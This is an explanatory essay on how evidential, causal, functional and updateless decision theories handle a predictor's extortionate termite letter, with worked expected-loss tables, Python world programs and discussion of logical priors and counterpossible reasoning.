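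Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game that Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an agent that can fully simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human trusts the agent to predict him, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. A threatener could exploit a target's foresight in the same way, although the game itself contains no threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might protect itself by ignoring evidence that a threat is credible. This would deter only a threatener who expected it before committing to the threat.

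### Whether refusers get a free warning

A threat can only make its target worse off, but Yudkowsky suggests that the letter can benefit someone who refuses to pay. The predictor can't get money from her, but if she has termites it might still send her the letter, perhaps to build its credibility with evidential reasoners who do pay. She would then learn about the termites for free.

The warning is genuine, but under the usual rule for sending the letter, a payer can get the same information. For her, the letter's absence is as clear a sign of termites as its arrival is for a refuser. If both women know that the predictor is at work and when its letter would have come, both always learn the condition of their houses, but the payer spends $1,000 whenever her house has no termites.

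A payer who isn't sure that a predictor is involved learns less from not getting a letter. The following comparison between her and a refuser assumes the usual 10% prior chance of termites.

| Chance that the predictor is at work | Chance of termites for a payer who gets no letter | Chance of termites for a refuser who gets no letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 91.7% | 0.1% |
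| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The refuser has an advantage in the upper rows. If the predictor is at work and her house is infested, she gets a letter that tells her so for certain, while a payer with termites gets no letter and may not think to worry. This helps the refuser only if acting early reduces the damage, which the original story does not allow for. If prompt treatment saved $200,000, a letter that always came when she had termites would be worth $20,000 to her on average. A payer could hire an inspector to make up for the missing letter, so the refuser's advantage can't exceed the cost of a reliable inspection.

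The comparison changes under Yudkowsky's shorter wording of the letter, in which the predictor does not promise to write whenever exactly one of the two statements is true. A predictor that cared only about money would then write to every payer with a sound house and to no refusers. A payer who knew this could still infer termites from not getting a letter, so she would always learn the condition of her house. She would pay $900 on average. A refuser would learn nothing unless the predictor had some other reason to write to her.

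## Refusing by choosing a policy

Someone choosing a policy compares how an owner who would pay and one who would refuse fare overall, including in cases where no letter comes. For the termite letter, the owner who would refuse does better, however accurate the predictor is.

### What each policy costs

Let *p* be the chance of termites before any letter arrives, and *a* the chance that the predictor forecasts correctly. An owner whose policy is to refuse never gives the predictor anything. She loses L if she has termites and nothing if she doesn't:

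expected loss from refusing = *p*L

An owner whose policy is to pay has termites just as often, so she loses the same amount to them on average. She also loses c whenever the letter comes. Her house may be sound and the predictor may correctly expect her to pay, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Or she may have termites and the predictor may wrongly expect her to refuse, which has probability *p*(1 − *a*). So:

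expected loss from paying = *p*L + c[(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *a*)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that a payer gets the letter. It can't be negative, so refusing is never the worse policy. The two policies tie only if a payer is certain not to get the letter, as when the predictor is perfect and the house is sure to have termites. The damage, L, adds the same amount to both losses and cancels out, although its size leads an evidential reasoner to pay once she has the letter.

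| Accuracy of the predictor | Chance that a payer gets the letter | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | $100,000 | $100,900 |
| 99% | 89.2% | $100,000 | $100,892 |
| 90% | 82% | $100,000 | $100,820 |
| 50% | 50% | $100,000 | $100,500 |

In the running example, a more accurate predictor takes more money from payers, because most houses are termite-free and an accurate predictor writes to nearly every payer with a termite-free house. If termites were more likely than not, a more accurate predictor would take less.

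Deciding at random whether to pay when the letter arrives doesn't help either. Under any policy, the owner's expected loss is *p*L plus c times the chance that she pays. Always refusing makes that chance zero, so no mixture of paying and refusing has a lower expected loss.

### How an FDT agent calculates

Yudkowsky and Soares call their imaginary follower of FDT Fiona. She arrives at the same figures by asking what would follow from each possible output of her own decision procedure:

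1. She starts with probabilities that don't yet take the letter into account, and with a graph of what depends on what. Unlike the graph that Carl, the follower of CDT, uses, hers has a node for what her procedure outputs when its input is the letter.
2. She sets that output to "pay". This changes what she would do with the letter, and it also changes the forecast, because the predictor is forecasting that same output.
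3. She works out when the letter would then come. With a perfect predictor, it would come only if the house were sound.
4. She leaves the chance of termites at 10%, because nothing about the house depends on her procedure.
5. She sets the output to "refuse", goes through the same steps and picks the output with the smaller expected loss.

Her formula has the same form as CDT's, with the intervention moved from the act to the procedure:

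value of act *a* under FDT = the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s* | do(the procedure outputs *a*)) × the value of doing *a* in *s*

*Cheating Death in Damascus* sums up the difference with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Soares and Levinstein add that FDT still tells an agent which act to perform, not which algorithm to have.

However, one figure is wrong in their account of the agent's reasoning about the letter. Their agent says she will lose $1,001,000 if she has termites and pays, and she concludes that refusing is better with or without termites. But if the predictor is perfect, a payer with termites gets no letter and keeps her $1,000. Soares gives the right figure, $1,000,000, in the exchange that MIRI published. Refusing and paying therefore cost the same if the house has termites, and refusing is better by $1,000 if it doesn't, so the whole $900 advantage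 comes from the 90% of houses without termites.

Carl would give the stray figure. Suppose an owner with termites has received the letter and refused. What would have happened if she had paid depends on how she reasons.

| How she reasons | Would the letter have come? | Would she have had termites? | What would she have lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| like Eve (EDT) | yes | no | $1,000 |
| like Carl (CDT) | yes | yes | $1,001,000 |
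| like Fiona (FDT) | no | yes | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor is perfect, an agent can't have termites, receive the letter and also pay. Anyone who imagines paying therefore has to drop one of the other assumptions. Eve imagines that there are no termites, Carl that the predictor was wrong, and Fiona that no letter came. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, Fiona would have been running her procedure on a different input, one without the letter.

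Oddly, Fiona judges paying, in the case where she has termites, by imagining a situation in which nobody asks her for money and she doesn't pay. Schwarz objects to this kind of reasoning in his own blackmail case, because in ordinary English it is trivially true that if the agent paid, she would pay. He thinks supporters of FDT should talk about what would happen if FDT recommended the act, instead of what would happen if the agent performed it. He also asks why the agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of person who would choose it. For the letter, that supposition amounts to choosing a policy, and it gives the same expected losses of $100,000 and $100,900.

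### Choosing which worlds are consistent

Soares describes the same choice without a graph. If the predictor is perfect, an owner who refuses has either both termites and a letter or neither, and an owner who pays has either termites or a letter, but not both. Soares told his correspondent that the owner's choice determines which of these two pairs of outcomes is consistent. Each pair includes one outcome with termites, so her choice doesn't affect whether she has them. If she pays, she spends $1,000 to make the letter come only when her house is sound.

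The correspondent was suspicious of this, because never paying might be the best strategy before the letter arrives, but someone who already has the letter seems to do better by paying, since anyone who gets the letter and pays must have a house without termites. Soares gave two answers. The first was that paying has no effect on the termites, so anyone who pays wastes $1,000, whatever she has learned. This is CDT's argument, and it doesn't involve policies.

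His other answer was that the owner shouldn't reason from the letter's arrival. Even while holding the letter, she should compare the two pairs of worlds, weighting them by the original chance of termites. She acts as though she doesn't yet know whether the situation she seems to be in is consistent.

That sounds strange because she can see the letter, but Soares defends it by describing how the predictor makes its forecast. When the predictor considers writing to an owner whose house is sound, it must predict what she would do if the letter came. If she would refuse, the letter would be false, so an honest predictor can't send it. What she would do in a situation that never arises therefore determines whether she hears from the predictor. "Forcing the contradiction never works," Soares writes, "but it always would've worked." Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory,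 in which players choose their early moves by reasoning about late stages of the game that rational players would never reach.

A policy of refusing mostly protects people who never receive a letter. Refusers with sound houses each keep $1,000 because they would have refused to pay. If the predictor is perfect, the only refusers who receive the letter are those with termites, and refusing doesn't change whether their houses have termites.

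Fiona therefore needs to leave the letter out of her starting probabilities. If she included it and was sure that she would refuse, she would be certain that she had termites. As she imagines it, paying would have meant getting no letter, so she would expect to lose $1,000,000 either way and have no reason to prefer refusing. Including the possibility that her house is sound would give her a reason to refuse. So would any chance of error, because a payer with termites would then sometimes get the letter and lose another $1,000.

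The correspondent also suspected that problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. In a related complaint, the blogger thiagovscoelho (2026) argues that Newcomb's problem can't arise as a decision problem, even if predictors are possible, because some of its assumptions conflict, including the assumption that the chooser knows the predictor is accurate. Such an argument might show that nobody could face a perfect predictor's letter, but the comparison of policies doesn't need a perfect predictor. At 99% accuracy, every combination of letter, termites and payment can occur, and one in a hundred refusers with sound houses gets a false letter. Refusing is still the better policy, by $892.

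### What the letter rules out

Unlike Eve, Fiona doesn't treat her act as evidence about the house, and she doesn't take the letter's arrival as given when she decides. Either change alone is enough to keep an agent from paying, so this case can't show that an agent needs both.

| How the agent values an option | Choosing an act after taking the letter into account | Choosing a policy before the letter |
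|---|---|---|
| as evidence (EDT) | pays | refuses |
| by its physical effects (CDT) | refuses | refuses |
| by what follows from her procedure's output (FDT) | refuses or is indifferent | refuses |

Carl refuses without thinking about policies. An evidential agent also refuses if she applies Eve's rule of choosing whatever would be the best news to policies, using the probabilities she had before the letter. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. Learning whether she is a payer or a refuser wouldn't change her 10% chance of termites, so being a refuser is better news by $900.

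An evidential owner can move from one cell of the table's first row to the other by opening an envelope. Suppose she is walking to her mailbox, knowing that the predictor is at work and that the letter is either already there or not. Before she looks, she would like to bind herself to refuse, but once she has read the letter, she wants to pay. If she can't bind herself, she would spend up to $900 to be able to burn her mail unread, since an owner who never reads the letter never pays. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of FDT that its followers never place a negative value on information. Carl doesn't place a negative value on it in this case either, because he would refuse after reading the letter.

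An updateless evidential agent still treats her policy as evidence about whether she has termites, and in a different town this could lead her to pay. Suppose 10% of refusers there have termites but only 9% of payers do, for reasons unrelated to the predictor, and nothing she knows about herself explains the difference. With a perfect predictor, she would expect to lose $90,910 as a payer and $100,000 as a refuser, so she would choose to pay. Carl and Fiona would refuse, because becoming a payer wouldn't protect anyone's house. In the original story, payers and refusers have termites equally often, so she would refuse too.

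It can't separate Carl from Fiona either. A test that Yudkowsky and Soares use on older problems helps explain why. They imagine offering a follower of CDT a chance to bind herself before anyone makes a prediction. In Newcomb's problem, she would bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it. In the smoking lesion problem, she would refuse to bind herself to abstain, because this wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. She would also refuse to bind herself to pay when the termite letter comes, because this would cost her $900 on average and wouldn't protect her house. Her policy doesn't affect the termites, just as it doesn't affect the lesion. It does affect the predictor's forecast, but the forecast determines only whether a letter comes, and the letter does no damage.

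Carl and Fiona would choose differently if the sender's forecast determined whether a house got termites. Suppose a different sender secretly put termites in the house of every owner it expected to refuse, left the other houses alone, and then asked everyone for $1,000. If its forecasts were always right and no house had termites already, payers would lose $1,000 and refusers would lose $1,000,000. Fiona would pay, and so would the updateless evidential agent. Carl would refuse, reasoning that his house either had termites or didn't by the time he read the demand. Choosing by policy therefore leads an agent to pay some demands and refuse others.

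The original letter does count against the combination of taking the letter as given and ranking single acts by how good they would be as news. A defender of that combination can't easily complain that the problem is rigged. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it. They accept that a mind reader could reward or punish people for following a particular theory, and that no theory is safe from this. The termite predictor passes their test because it responds only to whether the owner would pay, regardless of how she decides. They also say they haven't found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, though in this one it only ties with CDT.

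### Why keep to a plan made without the letter

The obvious objection to choosing by policy is that it seems to ignore relevant information. The expected losses of $100,000 and $100,900 both assume a 10% chance of termites. An owner who has received the letter and intends to refuse no longer believes the chance is 10%. If the predictor is perfect, she is certain that she has termites. People normally revise their plans when they learn something relevant. Someone who planned a picnic because the forecast was good stays home if it rains.

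But information is a reason to change a plan only if it changes which act is best. Under CDT, the letter doesn't change which act is best, because refusing saves $1,000 however likely termites are. Soares's correspondent granted that FDT is best in advance, but said that someone who cares only about her own life from now on should do what is best for her given what she knows, as CDT advises. An owner following this advice would still refuse to pay. The objection therefore matters here only to someone who already treats her act as evidence about the house, and a good reply has to give Eve a reason to refuse.

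One reply is that Eve should have committed herself to refusing before the letter came, when she agreed it was the better policy. Soares says that anyone who can make binding commitments should commit now to behaving as FDT recommends in every problem that begins in the future. He says he has done so himself and needs no special mental ritual to follow through, just as someone can keep a New Year's resolution simply by deciding to. He allows that some people may lack the willpower, just as they may fail to live up to the correct moral theory.

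This helps an owner who made the commitment and can keep it, but Eve may not have made it and may be unable to keep it. She learns the predictor's rule from the letter, so only a very general commitment made earlier would cover her case. If she never made one, it isn't clear why a promise she merely would have made should bind her.

She might even use this point to defend her theory, saying that her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines this defence, which he draws from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. According to what he calls the Binding Principle, a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

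He discusses a case from Arntzenius that has much in common with the letter. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she bets on the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7. The evidential bettor would do equally well if she could commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictions.

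Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly when she can't bind herself. The bad result would be excusable if every theory led to it without binding, but Meacham constructs a theory that avoids it, cohesive decision theory.

Under this theory, an agent considers comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. She finds the strategy with the highest expected value by her initial probabilities and values, then performs the act it assigns to her present problem. The theory has an evidential version, which conditions on following the strategy, and a causal version. She doesn't need to have made a plan or promise earlier, and Meacham says the theory requires no more willpower than the standard theories. The evidential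 version is an updateless form of EDT, so an owner who followed it would refuse the letter's demand even if she had never thought about predictors.

In a footnote, Meacham answers the charge that the agent ignores information. The strategies take her current beliefs into account, because the act they assign depends on what she believes when she faces the problem. The homeowner uses the letter to find out which instruction applies to her, but not to rank the strategies again.

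Critics may still ask why she should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. Meacham thinks this begs the question if "reasonable" means having the highest expected value by current beliefs, since that is the rule in dispute. If the critics are asking why anyone should accept cohesive decision theory, he answers that it gives better verdicts. This shows that the objection isn't neutral, but it won't persuade Eve, who doesn't agree that refusing to pay is a better verdict.

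A test that Meacham takes from Brian Skyrms gives a stronger objection to Eve's choice, because it judges her by her own standard. A decision rule recommends itself if, by its own measure, no other way of acting looks better than following it. Meacham finds that EDT fails this test in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and it also fails in the case of the letter. Before any letter arrives, Eve can work out that she has a 90% chance of getting one and will pay if she does. Valued as news, this is $900 worse than being someone who refuses. She can reply that she has since learned more, but she expected to learn it and already wished that she wouldn't act on it. CDT passes the test in this case, since Carl would choose in advance exactly what he will do later.

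### Which beliefs to set aside

An agent who chooses by policy has to decide which of her beliefs to leave out when she ranks policies. Meacham considers using the beliefs she actually started with, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, or those of an ideal person in her situation. Both are hard to specify. Someone with no evidence wouldn't know what termites were, and an ideal person would have to know about the predictor but not about the letter. The homeowner learned of both when she opened the envelope, so she may never have known about one without the other, yet she has to reason as if she knew only about the predictor.

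The choice of starting point makes almost no difference to whether she should pay. Refusing costs no more than paying for every value of *p* and *a*, so she gets the same answer whether she evaluates the policies from that morning or from her childhood. She only has to assume that payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites, without assuming that the letter has come.

In other problems, a policy chooser can knowingly take a loss. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she may see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, and leave the $1,000 behind because people who would take it seldom find the million. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, she is dying in a desert, and a driver who can read faces will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 there. Fiona pays, so she gets the ride, even though she is already safe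 when she reaches a cash machine and paying then gains her nothing. Meacham admits that his theory has another drawback. It would send an alcoholic to a bar where she expects to start drinking, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should consider how its dispositions will affect the situations it meets, but he denies that this tells the agent what to do once it is in one of them. He also points out that FDT takes more into account than the agent's own dispositions. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. This follows from the logical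 correlation between his decision and his father's. If he considered only the physical effects of his own policy, he would remain childless, since nothing about him could have caused his father's decision.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a principle, called Guaranteed Payoffs, that rules out such losses. Under it, someone who knows exactly what each option will bring her should take the one that brings more. Leaving a visible $1,000 in a box violates the principle, as does paying the driver in the city, but refusing to pay after receiving the letter doesn't. Suppose the owner calls an inspector before she answers. Whether or not he finds termites, paying would leave her $1,000 worse off. Even Eve would refuse after hearing either report, provided the predictor was fallible enough for both acts to remain possible. Her reason for paying depends on not knowing the condition of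 her house, so she is at least as open to the charge of ignoring information as someone who keeps to a policy.

Carl can use this argument, but Fiona can't rely on it. In Newcomb's problem, she would take only one box even though a friend who had looked inside the closed box would advise her to take both, whatever he saw.

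## Refusing through preferences over the outputs of world programs

Someone who chooses by policy has to explain why she ranks her options by probabilities she hasn't updated on the letter. On Wei Dai's theory, she starts instead from what she wants to happen in every world she cares about, and gives the answer that would best bring that about.

In the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and must return an output Y. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, which affects what the program does next. The choice of Y also affects any programs that call a different procedure that always gives the same answers as S.

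Dai then treats the physical universe as a program, or some other mathematical object, that has S inside it. Such an object is a world program. An agent built to his design works like this:

1. It starts with a list of world programs and a utility function that ranks the ways in which all of them together could run.
2. When it receives X, it considers each possible output Y and estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on that input.
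3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

value of output *Y* = the sum, over all combinations *E* of ways the programs could run, of P(*E*, if S returns *Y* on *X*) × U(*E*)

For the estimates, Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences of each output, though he admits that nobody knows how to build one. He also leaves open how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. His proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

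### The letter as two programs

Dai wrote his post five years before the letter first appeared, but his method applies to it directly. With a perfect predictor, two short programs in the Python language describe the homeowner's situation:

```
def termites():
    money = -1000000
    if S("letter") == "refuse":    # forecast
        if S("letter") == "pay":   # her answer
            money = money - 1000
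    return money

def no_termites():
    money = 0
    if S("letter") == "pay":       # forecast
        if S("letter") == "pay":   # her answer
            money = money - 1000
    return money
```

Each program can call S twice. In the outer call, the predictor works out what the owner would do with the letter and sends it only if the condition holds. In the inner call, the owner reads the letter and answers it.

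S always returns the same answer to the same input, so the subtraction in the termite program can never run. The results are:

| World program | If S pays | If S refuses |
|---|---|---|
| termites | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| no termites | −$1,000 | $0 |

Refusing is never worse than paying, and it is better by $1,000 in the world without termites, so an agent that gives that world any positive weight should refuse. If that weight is 90%, refusing is better by $900 on average, as it was for Fiona, the follower of FDT. The agent doesn't need to know the weights or be able to add up gains and losses across worlds, as long as it prefers more money to less in each one.

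The agent takes the letter into account as the input to S, and looks for every place where a program calls S with that input. Both programs contain such a call. Even in the termite world, where no letter arrives if the owner would pay, the predictor calls S with the letter to make its forecast. The agent therefore has to consider both programs.

The same method also reproduces ordinary learning. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red. Its first answer is 50%. The first ball is red, and the agent receives the input "red". If the ball had been white, the program would never have called S with that input, so the agent can ignore every drawing order that begins with white. In the remaining orders, four of the other nine balls are red, so its best answer is 4/9, or about 44%. Updating would give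 the same answer, although the agent never revised a probability.

If the predictor is fallible, a separate forecasting procedure replaces the outer call, and the agent has to work out how closely that procedure tracks S. At 99% accuracy, an owner with termites who would pay gets the letter by mistake 1% of the time and wastes $1,000. Refusing therefore saves $10 on average in the termite world and $990 in the other, so even an agent that cared only about the termite world would refuse.

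Dai later changed the theory so that the agent first finds the best policy and then applies it to the input it has received (McAllister 2011, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*). The change matters when the best answer to one input depends on how the agent would answer others. The two termite programs use only one input, so an agent using either version of UDT refuses to pay.

### Preferences that favour paying

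UDT doesn't by itself lead every agent to refuse. For example, an agent that cares only about worlds in which somebody reads the letter might pay. Dai's utility function can express this preference because it ranks complete runs of the programs, and a run includes whether anyone reads a letter.

This agent pays. If S pays, the only world with a reader is the one without termites, where the loss is $1,000. If S refuses, it is the one with termites, where the loss is $1,000,000. The world without termites has a weight of 90% and the one with termites 10%, so the agent counts a loss of $900 if S pays and $100,000 if S refuses. It would refuse only if the termite world had a weight below about 0.1%. If it averaged the losses over the worlds with readers instead of adding up their weighted losses, it would pay whatever the weights were, as Eve, who follows EDT, does.

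The agent's output determines which worlds have readers, and therefore which losses count. If the agent pays, nobody reads a letter in the termite world, so the agent ignores the loss there even though the house is still infested.

This agent is consistent in wanting to pay both before and after it reads the letter, whereas Eve changes her mind when she reads it. Any objection to its choice must therefore be an objection to its preferences, and for a homeowner that objection is strong. A million dollars' worth of damage is just as bad for her if no letter arrives, so she has to count both programs, and when she does, she refuses.

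### Probabilities or degrees of concern

Dai describes the weights as probabilities in a special case. If how much the agent values events in one world doesn't depend on events in another, its preferences amount to a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program could run. In general, the agent has just one utility function over all the programs together.

The weights can also express how much the agent cares about each world. Only the product of probability and concern affects its choices. One owner might give termites a 10% chance and care equally about a dollar in either world. Another might give both worlds a 50% chance but care nine times as much about a dollar in the world without termites. They would rank every output the same way, so nobody could tell them apart by their choices.

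Probability is harder to apply in the default setting Dai recommends, which follows the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Both termite programs would then describe real places, so 10% couldn't be the chance that the infested one exists. It could still be the chance that a particular owner lives there, but Dai's agent never has to ask which world it lives in. The weight is then more naturally read as how much the agent cares about what happens in that world.

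The charge that a refuser ignores information is weaker on this reading. An owner can learn from a letter that she has termites, but that doesn't show she was wrong to care about a world without them. A critic may find it odd for an agent to keep caring about a world it knows it isn't in. Such caring costs the agent most in a problem called counterfactual mugging.

In Dai's version, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that starts with $100 and would pay ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse ends with $100 either way. Dai's agent pays when it sees heads, but only if it gives the tails world a weight above about 1%. If it stopped caring about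 that world on seeing heads, it would keep its money.

Refusing the letter requires no such sacrifice, because paying gains the owner nothing in either world.

### A disaster that depends on a digit of π

The termites could have come or stayed away. Suppose instead that the owner has signed a contract that will cost her $1,000,000 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. She can't calculate the digit and has no idea what it is, so she gives a 7 a probability of 10%. The predictor can calculate it, and sends her the letter only if either the digit is a 7 or she will pay $1,000, but not both.

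She can write the same two programs, with the digit in place of the termites, but one of them now describes something impossible, and she doesn't know which. Before any letter comes, she compares the programs in the same way and prefers refusing by $900.

The letter causes trouble if she uses it to learn mathematics. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she already knows that she will refuse. She can then infer from the letter that the digit is a 7. If she drops the other program from her list, as she would drop a program in which 1 + 1 = 3, she loses $1,000,000 either way and has no reason to refuse. The result is worse if she hasn't yet decided. She is working out what follows logically from each output, and given the letter, "S pays" implies that the digit is not a 7. If she treats the digit as something her output determines, she pays, for the same reason as Eve.

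To refuse for UDT's reason, the agent has to keep giving 90% of the weight to the possibility that the digit isn't a 7, even when she could prove that it is. This requires a prior over mathematical claims that she doesn't update. Without one, she could still use CDT's argument that paying can't change a digit of π. A fallible predictor would also help, as it does in the termite case.

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev (2012) gives an argument for keeping such a prior. He supposes that an AI must write a program that will face counterfactual mugging, with a digit of π as the coin. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program should pay amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI accepts, so it writes a program that pays even after proving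 that the digit is even. An agent that revised its weights after each calculation would therefore disagree with the agent that built it.

The same argument applies to the extortion letter. A designer who doesn't know the digit must choose between a program that pays and one that refuses. Choosing the one that pays is like taking a bet that loses $1,000 if the digit isn't a 7 and wins nothing if it is. Any designer would reject that bet and write the program that refuses.

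Slepnev finds the general conclusion startling because it seems to require an agent to accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests a compromise in which the agent declines to calculate certain things and relies on a logical prior inherited from its less capable creators. It would pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, but it would calculate the digit if someone offered it a simple bet. A commenter on Slepnev's post objects that discovering a mathematical fact, unlike discovering which world one is in, changes what the agent knows about the whole collection of worlds, and so how good every strategy looks. The commenter doesn't know how to weigh the agent's view before the discovery against its view afterwards, but leans towards not paying.

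A further difficulty affects counterfactual mugging more than the letter. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, proposes that Omega replace the step in the agent's code that checks the digit with the answer "even", then run the edited code. A commenter replies that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if an odd digit were even, so the result depends on how Omega edits the code. The commenter also points out that the problem disappears if Omega asks what the agent would do on being told that the digit is even, because Omega can run the agent on that input. The letter poses this easier kind of problem, because the predictor needs to know only what S returns when it reads the letter, and can find out without supposing anything false about π.

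Even if the owner can calculate the digit while she holds the letter, she can't do better than always refusing. If she would pay only when the digit is not a 7, she always gets the letter, and she pays $1,000 whenever the contract costs her nothing. If she would pay only when the digit is a 7, she never gets the letter and loses the same amount as someone who always refuses.

### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

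LICDT pays when the letter arrives. It uses a logical inductor, a reasoner that learns to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why it is hard to repair LICDT by making it choose using the probabilities it held before it learned anything relevant.

His example has an agent, a much more powerful predictor and a bit, *b*, that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the agent knows *b*. The agent takes either 5 or 10. When *b* is 1, the agent also receives a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would take 5 when *b* is 0.

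Suppose the reward is 100. An agent that always takes 10 averages 10. An agent that takes 5 when *b* is 0 and 10 when *b* is 1 gets 5 or 110, an average of 57.5. But when *b* is 0, there is no reward to win, so taking 5 looks like a loss. When *b* is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if *b* had been 0. An agent that makes each choice after learning *b* therefore comes to take 10 almost every time.

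Garrabrant argues that the example matters outside contrived problems. People sometimes refuse to say whether they know a secret, even when they don't, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do. Much of poker depends on the same idea. An agent that hadn't yet learned *b* would also want to commit to taking 5 when *b* was 0, so it would prefer to replace its own decision theory. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any theory.

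An ordinary Bayesian agent can solve this problem by going back to the prior it had before updating on any observations and choosing a policy from there. A logical inductor's beliefs are instead prices that come from traders that keep finding new patterns and a process that keeps proving new theorems, and Garrabrant says there is no underlying prior to go back to. An earlier attempt to supply one, called universal inductors, didn't work for this purpose.

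Using the inductor's prices from an early date wouldn't be enough either. A commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a post by Jessica Taylor, points out that an agent has to reason to learn how its source code is connected to its behaviour, and that a prior doesn't guarantee that it will get this right. The owner facing the π contract has to work out that if S pays, the letter comes only when the digit is not a 7. She needs to accept this mathematical fact while declining to accept the value of the digit, and nobody has a general rule for deciding which mathematical facts to accept.

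The obstacle doesn't arise for the original letter, because an infestation is not a mathematical fact. The owner can keep an ordinary 10% weight on termites and use any mathematics to work out the effects of her answer.

### Supposing that a procedure returns what it does not

Even with termites, the agent has to compare two outputs of a fixed procedure. If S in fact refuses, then "S pays" is false in every possible world, like a wrong answer to a sum. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible.

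The standard account of "if … were" doesn't help an agent rank outputs, because it makes every counterpossible true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish. On the standard account, it is true both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave exactly as they do. Likewise, it is true both that the owner would lose $1,000 if S paid and that she would win a million.

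Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes two ways to do better, one using graphs and the other using proofs. The graph, like the one Fiona uses, has a node for the agent's algorithm. In their longer report, they say that nobody knows how to build such a graph from a detailed physical description of the world. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in someone else's head or computer, perhaps in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It would also have to allow for people who predict it with a rough model, without running its algorithm. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* says that the existing graphs probably can't represent much beyond the same algorithm running in two places.

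In the letter case, failing to notice that the forecast depends on S would do little harm, because the owner would then reason like Carl, who follows CDT, and still refuse.

The other approach uses proofs instead of graphs. The agent takes a program that computes its expected utility and, starting with the best possible result, searches for a proof in a standard system of arithmetic that a given policy leads to that result. For the letter, the program adds 10% of the termite world's output to 90% of the other world's, so the possible results are −$100,000 and −$100,900. The agent finds no proof that paying leads to −$100,000, then finds a proof that refusing does, so it refuses. Soares and Fallenstein intend this as a definition of the best policy, not as a practical method, because no computer can always determine whether a proof exists.

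The method can fail when a procedure is too easy to predict. For example, an analyst might use the proof search to find the best policy for a machine that answers every letter with "refuse". She can prove that the machine doesn't pay. A false assumption implies everything, so she can also prove that if the machine pays, the result is −$100,000. If she tests paying first, the search stops there and returns paying as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example in which the method recommends the middle of three options for a program that always picks the worst.

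An agent that uses the proof search to make its own decisions avoids this problem. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose a certain policy, it could also prove that the policy led to the best result. It would then choose that policy, and the system of arithmetic would have proved something false. Soares and Fallenstein report that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that such an agent reliably picks the best policy for which it can prove a result.

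Agents that learn have a version of the same problem. Garrabrant calls it the other major obstacle, and illustrates it with an agent that chooses between $5 and $10. Suppose one trader in the agent's logical inductor holds most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The agent then takes the $5. Because the bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, it is void and the trader loses nothing. The trader can make the same bet next time, and the agent may never learn its mistake.

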